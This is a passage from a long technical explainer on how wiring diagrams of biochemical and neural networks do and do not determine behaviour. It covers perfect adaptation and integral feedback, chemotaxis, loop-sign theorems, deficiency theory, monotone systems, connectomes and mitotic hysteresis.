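| 2 | 1.86 | 1.10 | 2.86 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 2.98 | 0.67 |
| Much later | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

In both versions, S raises R, S raises X, and X lowers R. A drawing of every reaction would have one more arrow into X, for its constant production, but it would not give the rate. If that rate were 0.01 instead of 1, the step would leave R only 0.5% above its starting level.

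The speed of X also affects how R responds, although it has no effect on where R settles. If k₃ and k₄ are both 100, X follows the signal so closely that R rises by less than 2%. If both are 0.01, R almost doubles and then takes hundreds of time units to return.

Tyson and colleagues classify this circuit as feed-forward control because no component acts back on an earlier one. It is an incoherent feedforward loop, meaning that the input reaches the output by two routes with opposite effects.

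### Integral feedback

Feedback can also produce adaptation. Suppose that a molecule B lowers the output C, and that B changes at the rate

dB/dt = k(C − C*)

where C* is a fixed level. B stays constant only when C equals C*, so the output at any steady state is C*, whatever the signal. If a stronger signal pushes C above C*, B keeps accumulating until C has come back down. Engineers call this integral feedback, because B adds up, or integrates, the error over time.

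The store must not leak. Suppose that the output is simply the signal minus B, and that B also decays at a rate gB. The steady output is then

C = (kC* + gS) / (k + g)

If g is a tenth of k, about 9% of any change in the signal remains in the output, and if g equals k, half remains. Most proteins decay, and cell growth dilutes them, but a drawing of the loop between B and C usually leaves out both processes.

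Xiao and Doyle (2018), in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, describe it as well known that a large class of nonlinear systems has robust perfect adaptation if, and only if, it has integral feedback. "Robust" means that the adaptation does not depend on finely tuned parameters. Tyson's circuit looks like a counterexample, since its drawing contains no feedback loop. But with the parameters above, subtracting half of the first equation from the second gives

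d(X − R/2)/dt = X(R − 1)

The quantity X − R/2 accumulates the error in R, so the circuit contains an integral that no arrow represents. Constant production of X adds 1 to the right-hand side of the rate equation for X, so R = 1 is no longer a steady state.

### Bacterial chemotaxis

The best-studied case of adaptation is chemotaxis in *E. coli*, the bacterium's movement towards food. The cell swims in runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising, so it drifts towards the source. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that the cell is too small to compare concentrations at two places, so it compares them over time as it swims. It can do this across five orders of magnitude of background concentration because its tumbling rate returns to normal at each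 new background.

Attractant reduces the activity of the receptor complexes that control tumbling. Over minutes, the enzyme CheR restores this activity by attaching methyl groups to the receptors, while another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Active complexes also activate CheB, forming a negative feedback loop. After a change in attractant, the loop moves activity back toward its earlier level, but the arrows do not show whether activity returns to that level.

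The biocircuits chapter presents two models of this loop. In both, CheR is saturated and so adds methyl groups at a constant rate V_R. Saturation is plausible because there is only about one copy of CheR for every twenty receptor complexes. In the first model, CheB removes methyl groups from both active and inactive receptors. The balance between adding and removing them then depends on how many methylated receptors are inactive, which in turn depends on the attractant concentration. Adaptation is exact only if the enzyme levels happen to suit the two attractant concentrations being compared.

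In the second model, CheB works only on active receptors. If A is the amount of active receptor and m the total amount of methylated receptor, then

dm/dt = V_R − V_B·A/(K + A)

A at steady state = K·V_R / (V_B − V_R)

The attractant does not appear in either equation. The output A is the only variable that affects the rate at which m changes, so this is a form of integral feedback. If V_B is three times V_R, A settles at K/2. Doubling the amount of CheR raises that level to 2K, but A still returns to it after every change in attractant. Both models treat all of the CheB as permanently active, so the exact return comes from which receptors CheB works on, not from the arrow by which receptors activate CheB.

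In 1997 Barkai and Leibler studied a version with several methylation sites on each receptor. They changed all its parameters at random, thousands of times, and measured the total change each time by multiplying the factors by which the individual parameters had changed. Adaptation could remain close to exact even when the total was 10,000 or more, equivalent to four tenfold changes. The time the system took to adapt was much more sensitive to these changes.

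Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the idea in living cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999). They used a chemical inducer to control how much CheR the bacteria made, and filmed the cells before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. The table gives some of their results, which biocircuits read off the published graphs. A precision of 1 means that tumbling returned to its rate before the attractant was added.

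| CheR (normal = 1) | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 0.79 | 0.35 | 13 | 1.16 |
| 1.20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 3.26 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 5.74 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |

As CheR increased about 15-fold, the steady tumbling rate more than tripled and adaptation became about 22 times faster, but the precision of adaptation showed no consistent trend. Cells with no CheR did not tumble. The precision values scatter by almost 20%, too much to distinguish perfect adaptation from a close approximation, but they are hard to reconcile with a mechanism that needs finely tuned enzyme levels. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified integral feedback as the source of this robustness.

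### Every network of three proteins

Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, asked which topologies can adapt. They considered networks of an input protein A, an output protein C and a third protein B. Of the 19,683 possible patterns of signs, 16,038 have a path from A to C. For each of these, they drew 10,000 random parameter sets and used Michaelis–Menten rate laws to simulate the response to a 20% rise in the input. They counted a response as adaptation if the output moved by more than 20% at its peak and then settled within 2% of where it began.

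About 0.01% of the 160 million combinations passed. Ma and colleagues counted a topology as robust if it passed with more than ten of its 10,000 parameter sets, and 395 topologies did. In 166 of these, a negative feedback loop adjusts the output through B, which acts as a buffer. In the other 229, an incoherent feedforward loop runs through B, which opposes A's direct effect on the output in proportion to A.

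Most networks with the right general kind of loop did not adapt robustly. Among the 16,038 networks, 11,070 had at least one negative feedback loop and 2,916 had at least one incoherent feedforward loop. Even the successful designs worked with only a small share of the parameter sets. Between 5 and 133 of the 10,000 sets passed in the designs that Ma and colleagues illustrate, which range from the simplest to the more elaborate.

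These counts depend on the thresholds and on the range of parameters sampled. Tyson's circuit, with its original parameters, would fail the test even though it adapts perfectly, because a 20% step in the signal raises R by only about 10%.

B needs particular rate laws as well as the right arrows. Take a feedback network in which C activates B and B inactivates C. If B is the active share of that protein, a constant background enzyme with top speed V switches it off, and both enzymes have the same Michaelis constant K, then

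dB/dt = kC(1 − B)/(1 − B + K) − V·B/(B + K)

When K is very small, both fractions are close to 1 and the equation becomes dB/dt = kC − V. This is integral feedback with C* = V/k, and it relies on the same saturation of two enzymes that made Goldbeter and Koshland's cycle so steep. If a stronger input moves the active share of B from 30% to 60%, the steady output rises by 2.7% when K is 0.01, rises by 25% when K is 0.1, and more than doubles when K is 1.

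In the feedforward family, B must instead stay proportional to A, which requires the enzyme that activates B to be saturated and the one that inactivates it to be far from saturation. This family did better in the simulations, yet Ma and colleagues knew of no clear case of a cell using it to adapt well. They suggested that cooperative binding might be one reason, since it helps produce the saturation required for feedback but disrupts the proportionality required for feedforward.

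*Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*, a commentary by Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009), noted that the search covered less than 4% of the parameter space and assumed that the total amount of each protein was fixed. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* (2026) used a newer method and recovered 31 of the 395 topologies, all in the same two families. But the method favours simple networks, so it is a weak test of whether complicated ones could adapt in a third way.

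### Why the signs are not enough

Ma and colleagues also approached the question by linearization. For a small change in the input, the change in the steady output is proportional to

(A on B) × (B on C) − (B on B) × (A on C)

where "A on B" means the effect of a small rise in A on the rate at which B changes, and so on. Perfect adaptation requires this expression to be zero. In the feedback family both products are zero. B has no effect on its own rate of change, which is what lets it act as an integrator. In the feedforward family the two products are equal but not zero. B's effect on itself is then negative, so the products can be equal only if the direct and indirect routes to the output have opposite signs.

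The same expression works for Tyson's circuit, with S, X and R in place of A, B and C:

1 × (−2R) − (−1) × 2 = 2 − 2R

In the original circuit, R settles at 1, so the expression is zero at every signal level. With constant production of X, R settles below 1, so the expression is positive and the steady output rises with the signal. Every slope has the same sign in both versions, so the signs show that the two routes oppose each other but not whether they cancel.

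### Networks of any size

A network of n molecules has a similar condition with up to (n − 1)! terms, which is 362,880 for ten molecules. Each term is the product of the effects along one route from input to output and the effects of loops and of molecules on themselves. *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* (Araujo and Liotta, 2018) proves that these terms disappear robustly only if each one is zero by itself or belongs to a group of non-zero terms that cancel. Every network with robust perfect adaptation therefore consists of two kinds of modules: opposer modules, which generalize the feedback family, and balancer modules, which have parallel routes and generalize the feedforward family.

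Larger networks can combine the two, but this takes at least five nodes, so a search of three-node networks could not have found it. In every case the key nodes also need special reaction kinetics. Araujo and Liotta give an example with twelve nodes that can adapt in two ways. If node 6 has the right kinetics, it forms an opposer module upstream, and a balancer module downstream completes the adaptation. If node 7 has them instead, the whole network is a single opposer module, and every node except 1 and 7 adapts. The arrows are the same in both cases, so they do not show which mechanism the network uses or which molecules return to their earlier levels.

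Bhattacharya, Raman and Tangirala (2022), in *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches*, also concluded that adaptation needs negative feedback or opposing feedforward routes. Their conditions covered stability and required the output to respond at all. In reply, Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*, argued that these structures were special cases of the ones they had identified, and that the other paper had mixed up the two kinds of module. They added that any feedback loop containing an opposer node must be negative. Their classification assumes that the network is stable, which they acknowledge is exceedingly hard to determine for large networks in general.

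They also pointed out that Ma and colleagues' networks were only almost perfect, because a real enzyme's Michaelis constant is never zero. Some reactions can integrate exactly. In a design called antithetic integral control, two molecules bind and disable each other. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate p and Z₂ at a rate qC, in proportion to the output. Each binding event removes one copy of both, so the binding rate drops out of the difference between them:

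d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = p − qC

If the network settles, C must be p/q. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo (2023) write in *Protein–protein complexes can undermine ultrasensitivity-dependent biological adaptation* that researchers have found this mechanism in natural cells and built it into synthetic ones. But the equation leaves out dilution by growth, which would make the store leak. *Dynamical mechanisms of growth-feedback effects on adaptive gene circuits* (2025) describes a systematic search for adaptive circuits that fail because they interact with the host cell's growth, an influence that a drawing of the circuit alone would omit.

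### Necessary but not sufficient

A network can show robust perfect adaptation to a constant change in signal only if its wiring contains an opposer or a balancer structure, whatever its parameters. Having one of these structures doesn't guarantee that it will adapt. A complete and correct diagram is therefore more useful for ruling out this kind of adaptation than for establishing it. If a cell adapts this way but its diagram has neither structure, the diagram is probably missing a link.

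A network can have suitable wiring and still not adapt as expected because of protein complexes that the diagram doesn't show. Michaelis–Menten equations leave out the protein held in complexes between enzymes and their targets. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo added all four of these complexes to a two-protein version of the feedback network, in which A is both input and output and B is the integrator, and simulated it with 300,000 parameter sets.

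The level of free active A never held steady across a range of inputs, but the total amount of active A, both free and bound to B, sometimes did. When this total adapted, almost all of it was bound to B, leaving practically no free active A. A downstream molecule that responded only to free A would therefore receive no adapted signal.

The pool adapted in about 5.5% of the sampled parameter space, close to the 6.4% for free A in the simplified model, but usually over a much narrower range of inputs. In one example, solving the simplified equations with Jeynes-Smith and Araujo's parameters gives near-constant output up to an input of about 3, but they had to plot inputs between 0 and 0.01 to show any adaptation in the full model. The mismatch was worst when A and B greatly outnumbered the background enzyme, which is when biochemists normally consider the simplified equations safe.

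This result applies to adaptation that relies on two saturated enzymes, a mechanism that no one had definitely identified in a cell when Jeynes-Smith and Araujo wrote. It doesn't contradict the chemotaxis experiments, which measured adaptation directly in the tumbling of whole cells, or the theorem about modules, since the full model still has the required feedback loop. But anyone who predicted from that loop that free active A would adapt would be wrong, and redrawing the same two arrows more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

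## What can be proved from the wiring alone?

The result about opposer and balancer modules is one of several theorems, including some about switches and oscillations, that use the wiring alone to rule out a behaviour whatever the parameters. How useful these theorems are depends on what one wants to know about a network, and biologists who argue over whether structure determines function don't always want to know the same thing.

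### Four genes without a loop

Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (*Network motifs*, 2006) studied the bi-fan, a pattern in which genes X and Y each regulate both Z and W. By one count it is the most common small pattern in the gene networks of *E. coli* and baker's yeast. They modelled five variants, each with about 30 differential equations, and applied steady inputs, hour-long pulses to both genes at once, and pulses to one gene and then the other. They found no behaviour characteristic of the bi-fan. With steady inputs, variant A passed its two inputs through as outputs, variant C acted as a logical AND, and variant C′ as a logical OR.

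Some of this variety is visible in the drawing. Variants A, B and D include repression, while every arrow in C activates, so a diagram with signs distinguishes them from C. Comparing C with C′ is a better test of what the arrows leave out, because the two have the same arrows and signs, and the simulations used the same kinetic parameters. In C the gene is expressed only when both activators bind, while in C′ either one is enough. If one activator occupies its site 90% of the time and the other 10%, independently, a gene that needs both is on 9% of the time and a gene that needs either is on 91%.

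The bi-fan contains no feedback, so static diagrams can also fail for networks without loops. Adding an AND or OR symbol to the drawing easily fixes this case, but another in the same paper is harder to draw. If Y's protein binds first, it blocks gene W, but if X's protein binds first, W also needs Y's protein. The arrow from Y to W therefore has no fixed sign.

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied that structure does fix other properties. They used Boolean models, in which each gene is either on or off and all genes update together according to a table of rules. They took all 104 distinct ways of wiring three genes and tried every possible set of rules. They measured the number of different cycle lengths that a wiring can produce, counting a fixed state as a cycle of length 1, and the basin entropy. A basin is the set of starting states that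 lead to the same cycle. If basin i holds a share sᵢ of all the states, the entropy is −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, which is zero when every starting state leads to the same cycle.

The feedforward loop has 128 possible sets of rules, and under each one, all eight starting states end in a single fixed state. A three-gene ring has 64 possible sets of rules and can produce cycles of length 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average basin entropy of 0.364. Across the 104 wirings, those with a feedforward loop but no three-gene ring tended to score low on both measures relative to their number of arrows, while those with two- or three-gene feedback loops and no feedforward loop tended to score high.

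These findings are compatible with those of Ingram and colleagues. Ahnert and Fink accept that structure does not determine which genes end up on. The bi-fan has no loop, so each variant has a single end state for given constant inputs, but this doesn't show whether a variant uses AND or OR. The result for the feedforward loop can also be proved without simulation. Its first gene has no input, so it is constant after one step, the second after two, and the third after three.

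Ahnert and Fink also argued that the two measures matter for evolution, because wirings with high values are rarer in four real networks. The correlations are strong, at about −0.8, but they are between changes from one wiring to the next in a list of 13. The values themselves diverge as arrows are added.

Boolean models also miss some of what a wiring can do. *Asynchronous Boolean models coarsely sample continuous dynamics of regulatory networks* (2026) divided the possible parameters of one three-node network into 2,352 regions and worked out the dynamics in each. One region had six stable states and others had oscillations, but the regions that correspond to Boolean models did not capture the oscillations. A five-node network had about 152 billion regions, and finding ones that oscillate took a careful search.

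### A loop of the right sign

Around 1980 the biologist René Thomas conjectured that a network can have several steady states only if it contains a positive loop, and sustained oscillations only if it contains a negative loop. Both conditions are necessary, so they are most useful when the loop is absent and the corresponding behavior can be ruled out.

Soulé (2003), in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*, proved the first rule for differential equations in general, after others had proved special cases. The idea is easiest to see with two molecules. Write J₁₂ for the effect of a small rise in molecule 2 on the rate at which molecule 1 changes, and so on, as in the Jacobian. The determinant of this table with all its signs reversed is

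J₁₁J₂₂ − J₁₂J₂₁

If there is no positive loop, neither molecule boosts itself, so J₁₁ and J₂₂ are zero or negative and their product can't be negative. The loop between the molecules isn't positive either, so J₁₂J₂₁ is zero or negative, and the determinant J₁₁J₂₂ − J₁₂J₂₁ can't be negative. In larger networks, every determinant of this kind is also a sum of products of loops, and without a positive loop no such determinant can be negative.

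Soulé combined this with a theorem by David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido, which economists had used to find out when the prices of goods determine the prices of their inputs. If all these determinants are positive everywhere, no two states of the network have the same rates of change. Every steady state has rates of zero, so there can be at most one. A further argument covers determinants that are zero.

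For the two-gene toggle switch, the determinant is 1 − g², where g is the steepness of repression. When g passes 1, the determinant becomes negative and the shared level becomes unstable. The positive loop is present at every value of g, so it makes a switch possible but does not guarantee one.

The rule comes with conditions. The steady states must be nondegenerate, meaning that the determinant is not zero there, and the set of allowed concentrations must not include its own boundary. Soulé showed that the second condition matters with an example which, with a misprint corrected, is

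dx/dt = (y − 2)² − x² − 1

dy/dt = 4x − 2xy

for x and y of zero or more. It has no positive loop, yet it has steady states at y = 1 and y = 3, both with x = 0. It is not a plausible cell, because when x is zero and y is between 1 and 3, the first equation pushes x below zero. Soulé also proved that the boundary makes no difference if the positive loop is sought in a drawing that leaves out the decay of each molecule, as many drawings of gene networks do. His positive loop need only exist at some concentrations, since an activator at one level can be a repressor at another.

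The second rule is that stable oscillations require a negative feedback loop. In a cooperative system, where no molecule lowers another, a cycle can't attract nearby states. *Attractors in coherent systems of differential equations* (Angeli, Hirsch and Sontag, 2007) starts from this known result and characterizes the attractors of a wider class of systems, those with no negative directed loop. *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (2009) proves a version of the rule for networks with discrete levels and asynchronous updates, in which components need not change together.

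Whether a network cycles can depend on when its genes update. In a ring of three genes where each copies the state of the one before, and only one starts on, the "on" state travels round the ring forever if all three update together, even though the loop is positive. If the genes update one at a time, the ring can settle with all genes on or all off. So some of the cycles that Ahnert and Fink counted depend on the assumption that genes update together.

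### How often the rules settle the matter

In practice, most networks have loops of both signs. Blanchini, Giordano and Franco (2014) put most realistic biochemical networks in a "gray area" where oscillation and bistability are both possible in principle. Feliu and Wiuf (2015), in *Finding the positive feedback loops underlying multi-stationarity*, add that positive loops are abundant in reaction networks and that many do not affect the number of steady states. They developed a procedure for finding the loops that do, those whose removal leaves a single steady state.

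For networks drawn as chemical reactions, the first rule rarely rules out several steady states, because most of these networks contain a positive loop. When two molecules bind, each uses up the other, which counts as mutual inhibition and so forms a positive loop. A reversible reaction also forms one, because each side replenishes the other. Baudier, Fages and Soliman (2018), in *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels*, tested the rule on 506 published models. It ruled out several steady states in only 48, all of which were small and had linear reactions.

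They then ignored positive loops that arise trivially, such as those that use the same reaction twice or a reaction and its reverse. This raised the count to 105. Reversing the signs of all the arrows into chosen molecules and checking again for positive loops raised it to 160. This test took at most 0.05 seconds per model, even for one with 430 molecular species. About two thirds of the models remained undecided and may or may not have several steady states.

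The test succeeds, for example, on a model of the signalling pathway that leads to the protein Erk. The model has 33 species, 42 reactions and many positive and negative loops. The test shows that it can have only one steady state, which fits the published response curves and rules out the memory effect that a reader might reasonably expect from the diagram.

That conclusion depends on how the modellers wrote the enzyme reactions. Suppose one enzyme phosphorylates a protein twice and another dephosphorylates it twice. A model of this system can have several steady states if it includes the complexes between enzymes and protein, but not if it leaves them out and uses simple Michaelis–Menten rates. A model without the complexes can be bistable again if its rate law has the doubly phosphorylated protein tie up the dephosphorylating enzyme. Such complexes can therefore create a switch in this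 system, whereas Jeynes-Smith and Araujo found that they can undermine adaptation.

The shape of a network can rule out chaos, meaning irregular behavior that never repeats, as well as switches and rhythms. *Degradation rate uniformity determines success of oscillations in repressive feedback regulatory networks* (2018) uses an earlier theorem about single negative loops to show that the levels in a ring of repressors can only approach a steady state or a regular cycle. Other three-gene networks can be chaotic, depending on their parameters. *The influence of decay in dynamic models of gene regulatory networks* (Pokutnyi and Sadyrbaev, 2026) reports that changing the decay rates in such networks could alter the number and stability of the steady states and suppress chaos observed in earlier work.

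### Counting complexes, pieces and reactions

A theorem by Martin Feinberg and Friedrich Horn gives a much stronger guarantee. It needs a list of reactions that records how many molecules take part in each, such as 2A ⇌ B, in which two molecules of A join to make one of B. In this theory a complex is whatever stands at one end of a reaction arrow, here 2A or B, and not necessarily a group of molecules stuck together. A linkage class is a connected piece of the reaction drawing. The rank is the number of independent ways in which the reactions change the amounts. The deficiency is

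complexes − linkage classes − rank

The network 2A ⇌ B has two complexes and one linkage class. The forward reaction removes two A and adds one B, and the reverse reaction undoes this, so the rank is 1. The deficiency is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

The theorem also depends on whether the network is weakly reversible, which means that for every reaction, some chain of reactions leads from its products back to its reactants. If the deficiency is zero and the network is weakly reversible, then for any rate constants, each set of conserved totals has exactly one steady state with all amounts above zero, and that state is stable. *Weakly reversible deficiency zero realizations of reaction networks* (2025) calls the dynamics of such networks "exceptionally stable". The theorem requires mass action, in which each reaction's rate is proportional to the amounts of its reactants multiplied together, so it can't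 be applied directly to the Hill functions of the toggle and the ring.

In this small case, one can check the theorem by hand. If k is the forward rate constant divided by the reverse one, the steady state has B = kA². The total A + 2B never changes, so

A + 2kA² = total

The left side always increases with A, so the equation has one positive solution for any value of k. With a total of 3 and k = 1, both A and B settle at 1.

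If a network has a deficiency of zero but is not weakly reversible, it has no steady state with all amounts above zero, as *Product-form Poisson-like distributions and complex balanced reaction systems* (2015) states. The simplest example is the irreversible reaction A → B, which runs until no A is left.

Edelstein's network is A ⇌ 2A and A + B ⇌ C ⇌ B. Molecule A makes copies of itself, while B can bind it to form C, which can break up into B alone. The five complexes, A, 2A, A + B, C and B, form two pieces. The rank is 2, even though there are three reversible reactions, because turning A + B into C and then C into B removes one A overall, just as 2A → A does. The deficiency is therefore 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. *Mathematical Analysis of Chemical Reaction Systems* works through another network with five complexes in two pieces, but with a rank of 3. That network has a deficiency of zero, so no choice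 of its six rate constants can give it a second steady state.

A deficiency of 1 removes the guarantee. Let A copy itself at a rate h per molecule, and choose simple values for the other constants:

dA/dt = hA − A² − AB + C/2

dB/dt = −AB + 3C/2 − B/2

The total B + C is constant, here 32. If h is 9, there are steady states at A = 1, 2 and 4. Linearization shows that the outer two are stable and the middle one is not, so the network is a switch. If h is 5, the only steady state is at about A = 0.38, and if h is 12, it is at about A = 9.2.

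A deficiency of 1 doesn't show that a network has several steady states for some parameters either. A counterexample is the network 0 ⇌ A ⇌ 2A, in which A enters and leaves a cell and also makes copies of itself. Here 0 stands for the outside of the cell.

| Network | Complexes | Linkage classes | Rank | Deficiency | Positive steady states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A ⇌ B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Always one |
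| 0 ⇌ A ⇌ 2A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always one |
| A ⇌ 2A, A + B ⇌ C ⇌ B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | One or three in the cases above |

A related result, the deficiency one theorem, covers the second network but not the third. Among other conditions, it requires the deficiencies of the separate pieces to add up to that of the whole. Edelstein's network fails this condition because each piece has a deficiency of zero while the whole has a deficiency of one.

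Even in the zero case, the theorem guarantees only that small disturbances die away. Mathematicians have long expected that every positive starting state with the same totals leads to the steady state. According to *Quantum Techniques for Stochastic Mechanics* (2012), Horn and Roy Jackson thought they had proved this in 1972, but Horn realized in 1974 that they had not.

Occasionally the wiring guarantees that a switch is possible. *Disconnectivity in Multistationarity Regions of Cascade of Goldbeter--Koshland Loops* (2026) proves this for a family of cascades built from two or more of Goldbeter and Koshland's enzyme cycles. Whatever the rate constants, the cascade has more than one steady state at some total amounts of protein and enzyme. Whether a real cell has those amounts still has to be measured.

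### Opening the loop

The theorems so far use no measurements. Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag (2004), in *Detection of multistability, bifurcations, and hysteresis*, showed what one can conclude from the wiring plus a single measured curve. An experimenter cuts a positive loop at one link and holds the molecule that used to receive the feedback at a fixed level u. Once the network settles, the experimenter records the output k(u), then repeats the process for other values of u. The steady states of the intact network are the points where k(u) = u, which is where the curve crosses the diagonal on a graph. A crossing is stable if the curve is less steep than the diagonal there, and unstable if it is steeper.

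For the toggle with a gene strength of 4 and a Hill coefficient of 2, the curve is

k(u) = 4 / (1 + (4/(1 + u²))²)

The curve crosses the diagonal at the three steady states already found, 0.27, 1.38 and 3.73, with slopes of 0.25, 1.72 and 0.25. This is the production curve from the rate-balance plot, but the theorem holds however slowly protein Y adjusts and also applies to networks with too many molecules for a phase plane.

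Angeli and Sontag give the proof in *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, along with an example in which a protein has seven forms, each with one more phosphate than the last. The most phosphorylated form activates the enzyme that adds the phosphates. Their curve crosses the diagonal three times, and solving their equations gives crossings at almost zero, about 0.08 and about 0.86. They simulated the system from six starting states, and each run ended at one of the two stable levels.

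The method is valid only if the opened network is monotone, meaning that if one copy of it starts ahead of another and receives at least as much input, it stays ahead. "Ahead" can mean higher for some molecules and lower for others, as long as the choice is consistent. One can check this from the signs of the arrows in the wiring diagram alone, provided that each arrow keeps the same sign at all concentrations. The network is monotone if it has no negative loops, including those that appear only when one ignores the direction of the arrows. An incoherent feedforward loop fails this test, even though it contains no feedback, because its two routes have opposite signs.

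The theorem also requires that, at each fixed input, the opened network settle at the same steady state from any starting state, and that the amounts stay bounded when the loop is closed. The remaining technical condition is met if the input affects every molecule and every molecule affects the output, directly or indirectly. When all the conditions hold, almost every starting state leads to one of the stable crossings.

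Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag also proved that if the curve is S-shaped, the network is bistable for some range of feedback strengths. Changing the strength tilts the line that the curve has to cross. A line through the origin can cross an S-shaped curve three times, but it can cross a curve that rises from zero and only flattens at most once above zero. The strengths at which the line just touches the S-shaped curve are the thresholds for switching on and off. Angeli and Sontag point out that an experimenter could block the feedback, set the input by hand and measure the curve without knowing any rate constants.

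Without monotonicity, the same picture can mislead. Angeli and Sontag give an example based on a predator x and its prey y:

dx/dt = x(y − x)

dy/dt = 3y(u − x)

The output is a steep, increasing function of y. With these parameters, the curve crosses the diagonal three times, as it would for a switch. Both outer crossings are unstable, even though their slopes of about 0.77 and 0.67 would suggest stability, and the closed loop can oscillate indefinitely. With these equations, stability requires a slope below one third. The prey feeds the predator and the predator reduces the prey, which makes a negative loop inside the part of the network that the curve summarizes.

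Opening the loop also works for some negative loops. *Oscillations in I/O monotone systems under negative feedback* describes a test that repeatedly feeds the output back as the next input. If the values converge to the same level from every starting value, the intact network also settles, whatever the delay in the loop. For the three-gene ring with a Hill coefficient of 2, they converge when the gene strength is below 2. Below that strength, the drawing can omit the messenger RNA, or any other step that merely delays the signal, without missing an oscillation. Above it, the test is inconclusive. With equal RNA and protein lifetimes, the ring starts to oscillate only at a strength of 4.24.

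It is unclear how many real networks meet these conditions. Sontag's *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)* cites indications that biological networks are much closer to monotone than random networks with the same numbers of nodes and of positive and negative arrows. But the theorem doesn't apply to networks that are only close to monotone, and in the predator–prey example a single negative loop was enough to make the prediction fail.

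### Complete wiring diagrams of neurons

Neuroscientists now have nearly complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for some neural circuits. A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them, but usually not how strongly or how quickly each neuron responds. It therefore has the same problem as a pathway diagram, at a much larger scale.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to fill the gap by assuming what the circuit is for. They built a model of the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 64 types of neuron wired as in the connectome, and adjusted the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses until the model could detect movement in visual scenes. They had not fitted it to recordings of neurons, yet its predicted activity agreed with measurements from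 26 earlier studies.

This is strong evidence that wiring can reveal a lot about dynamics. But the result did not come from the wiring alone, because the model was trained on a task, and vision researchers already knew that these pathways detect motion. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the approach is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they generally are in brains.

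Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the problem with artificial networks, for which they knew the right answer. One network, the "teacher", stood for the brain. They gave a second network, the "student", the same synaptic weights but different parameters for its neurons, and trained it to match the teacher. In networks with feedback, a student could often learn to produce the teacher's output while its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's, so knowing every connection and its strength was often not enough to predict the activity.

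Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons often removed the ambiguity. When the student also had to reproduce those recordings, the activity of its other neurons came to match the teacher's. The theory can also help experimenters choose which neurons to record first.

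## What did measurements in living cells show that the diagrams did not?

A wiring diagram can mislead a biologist about a real cell in three ways. It may show all the relevant arrows correctly but omit the rates that determine what happens, show an arrow whose sign holds for one stimulus but not another, or lack the loop that produces the behaviour. A better drawing can add a missing loop and often explain a changing sign, so only the missing rates are a limitation of static diagrams in general. Experiments on natural circuits have found all three problems, though some of the clearest used cell extracts or purified proteins instead of whole cells.

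### Two thresholds for mitosis

A dividing cell has to alternate strictly between copying its chromosomes and separating them. Once the protein Cdc2 binds its partner cyclin B, it drives the cell into mitosis, the phase in which the chromosomes separate. The enzymes Wee1 and Myt1 switch Cdc2 off by attaching a phosphate, and the enzyme Cdc25 switches it on by removing the phosphate. Active Cdc2 inhibits Wee1 and activates Cdc25, which creates two positive feedback loops. It also triggers the destruction of cyclin B, which creates a negative one.

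In the early 1990s two models explained the cell cycle with these parts. Novak and Tyson proposed that the positive loops form a bistable switch and that the negative loop pushes it back and forth, as in a relaxation oscillator. According to *The bistable mitotic switch in fission yeast* (2024), they reasoned that separate thresholds for entering and leaving mitosis would make each step irreversible. Goldbeter proposed that a delayed negative loop was enough, without Wee1 or Cdc25, in which case Cdc2 could switch on and off at the same level of cyclin. Both models fitted the existing experiments, which had separately found a threshold for entering mitosis and one for leaving it.

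Sha, Moore and colleagues (2003) measured both thresholds for the same mitosis in *Hysteresis drives cell-cycle transitions in Xenopus laevis egg extracts*. They took the contents of crushed frog eggs, which keep cycling in a tube, blocked protein synthesis, and added fixed amounts of a cyclin B that the extract could not destroy. This disabled the negative loop and left only the positive loops active, much as in the opened-loop method of Angeli and colleagues. Sperm nuclei in the mixture showed which phase it was in.

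Extracts that started in interphase, the phase between divisions, stayed there at 32 nanomolar cyclin and entered mitosis at 40. Extracts already in mitosis stayed there at 24 nanomolar and left at 16. So at 24 and 32 nanomolar, an extract's phase depended on the phase it had started in, an effect called hysteresis.

Sha and colleagues blocked protein synthesis an hour later in the mitotic extracts, giving them more time to make Cdc25, which might have produced this result without a switch. In an unpublished follow-up, they blocked synthesis at the same time in both groups, and the threshold for leaving mitosis was still two to three times lower than the threshold for entering it.

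They also found that the switch slows down near its threshold. After they added cyclin, the extract took 60 minutes to enter mitosis at 40 nanomolar, 45 minutes at 50, and 30 minutes at 60 or above. Earlier experimenters had reported that the delay did not depend on the amount of cyclin, probably because they had not worked close enough to the threshold. Slowing is what one expects at a saddle-node bifurcation. Just above the threshold the low steady state has disappeared, but production still exceeds removal by very little there, so the system creeps past. If x is the distance from the slowest point and μ the excess over the threshold, then in suitable units

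dx/dt = μ + x²

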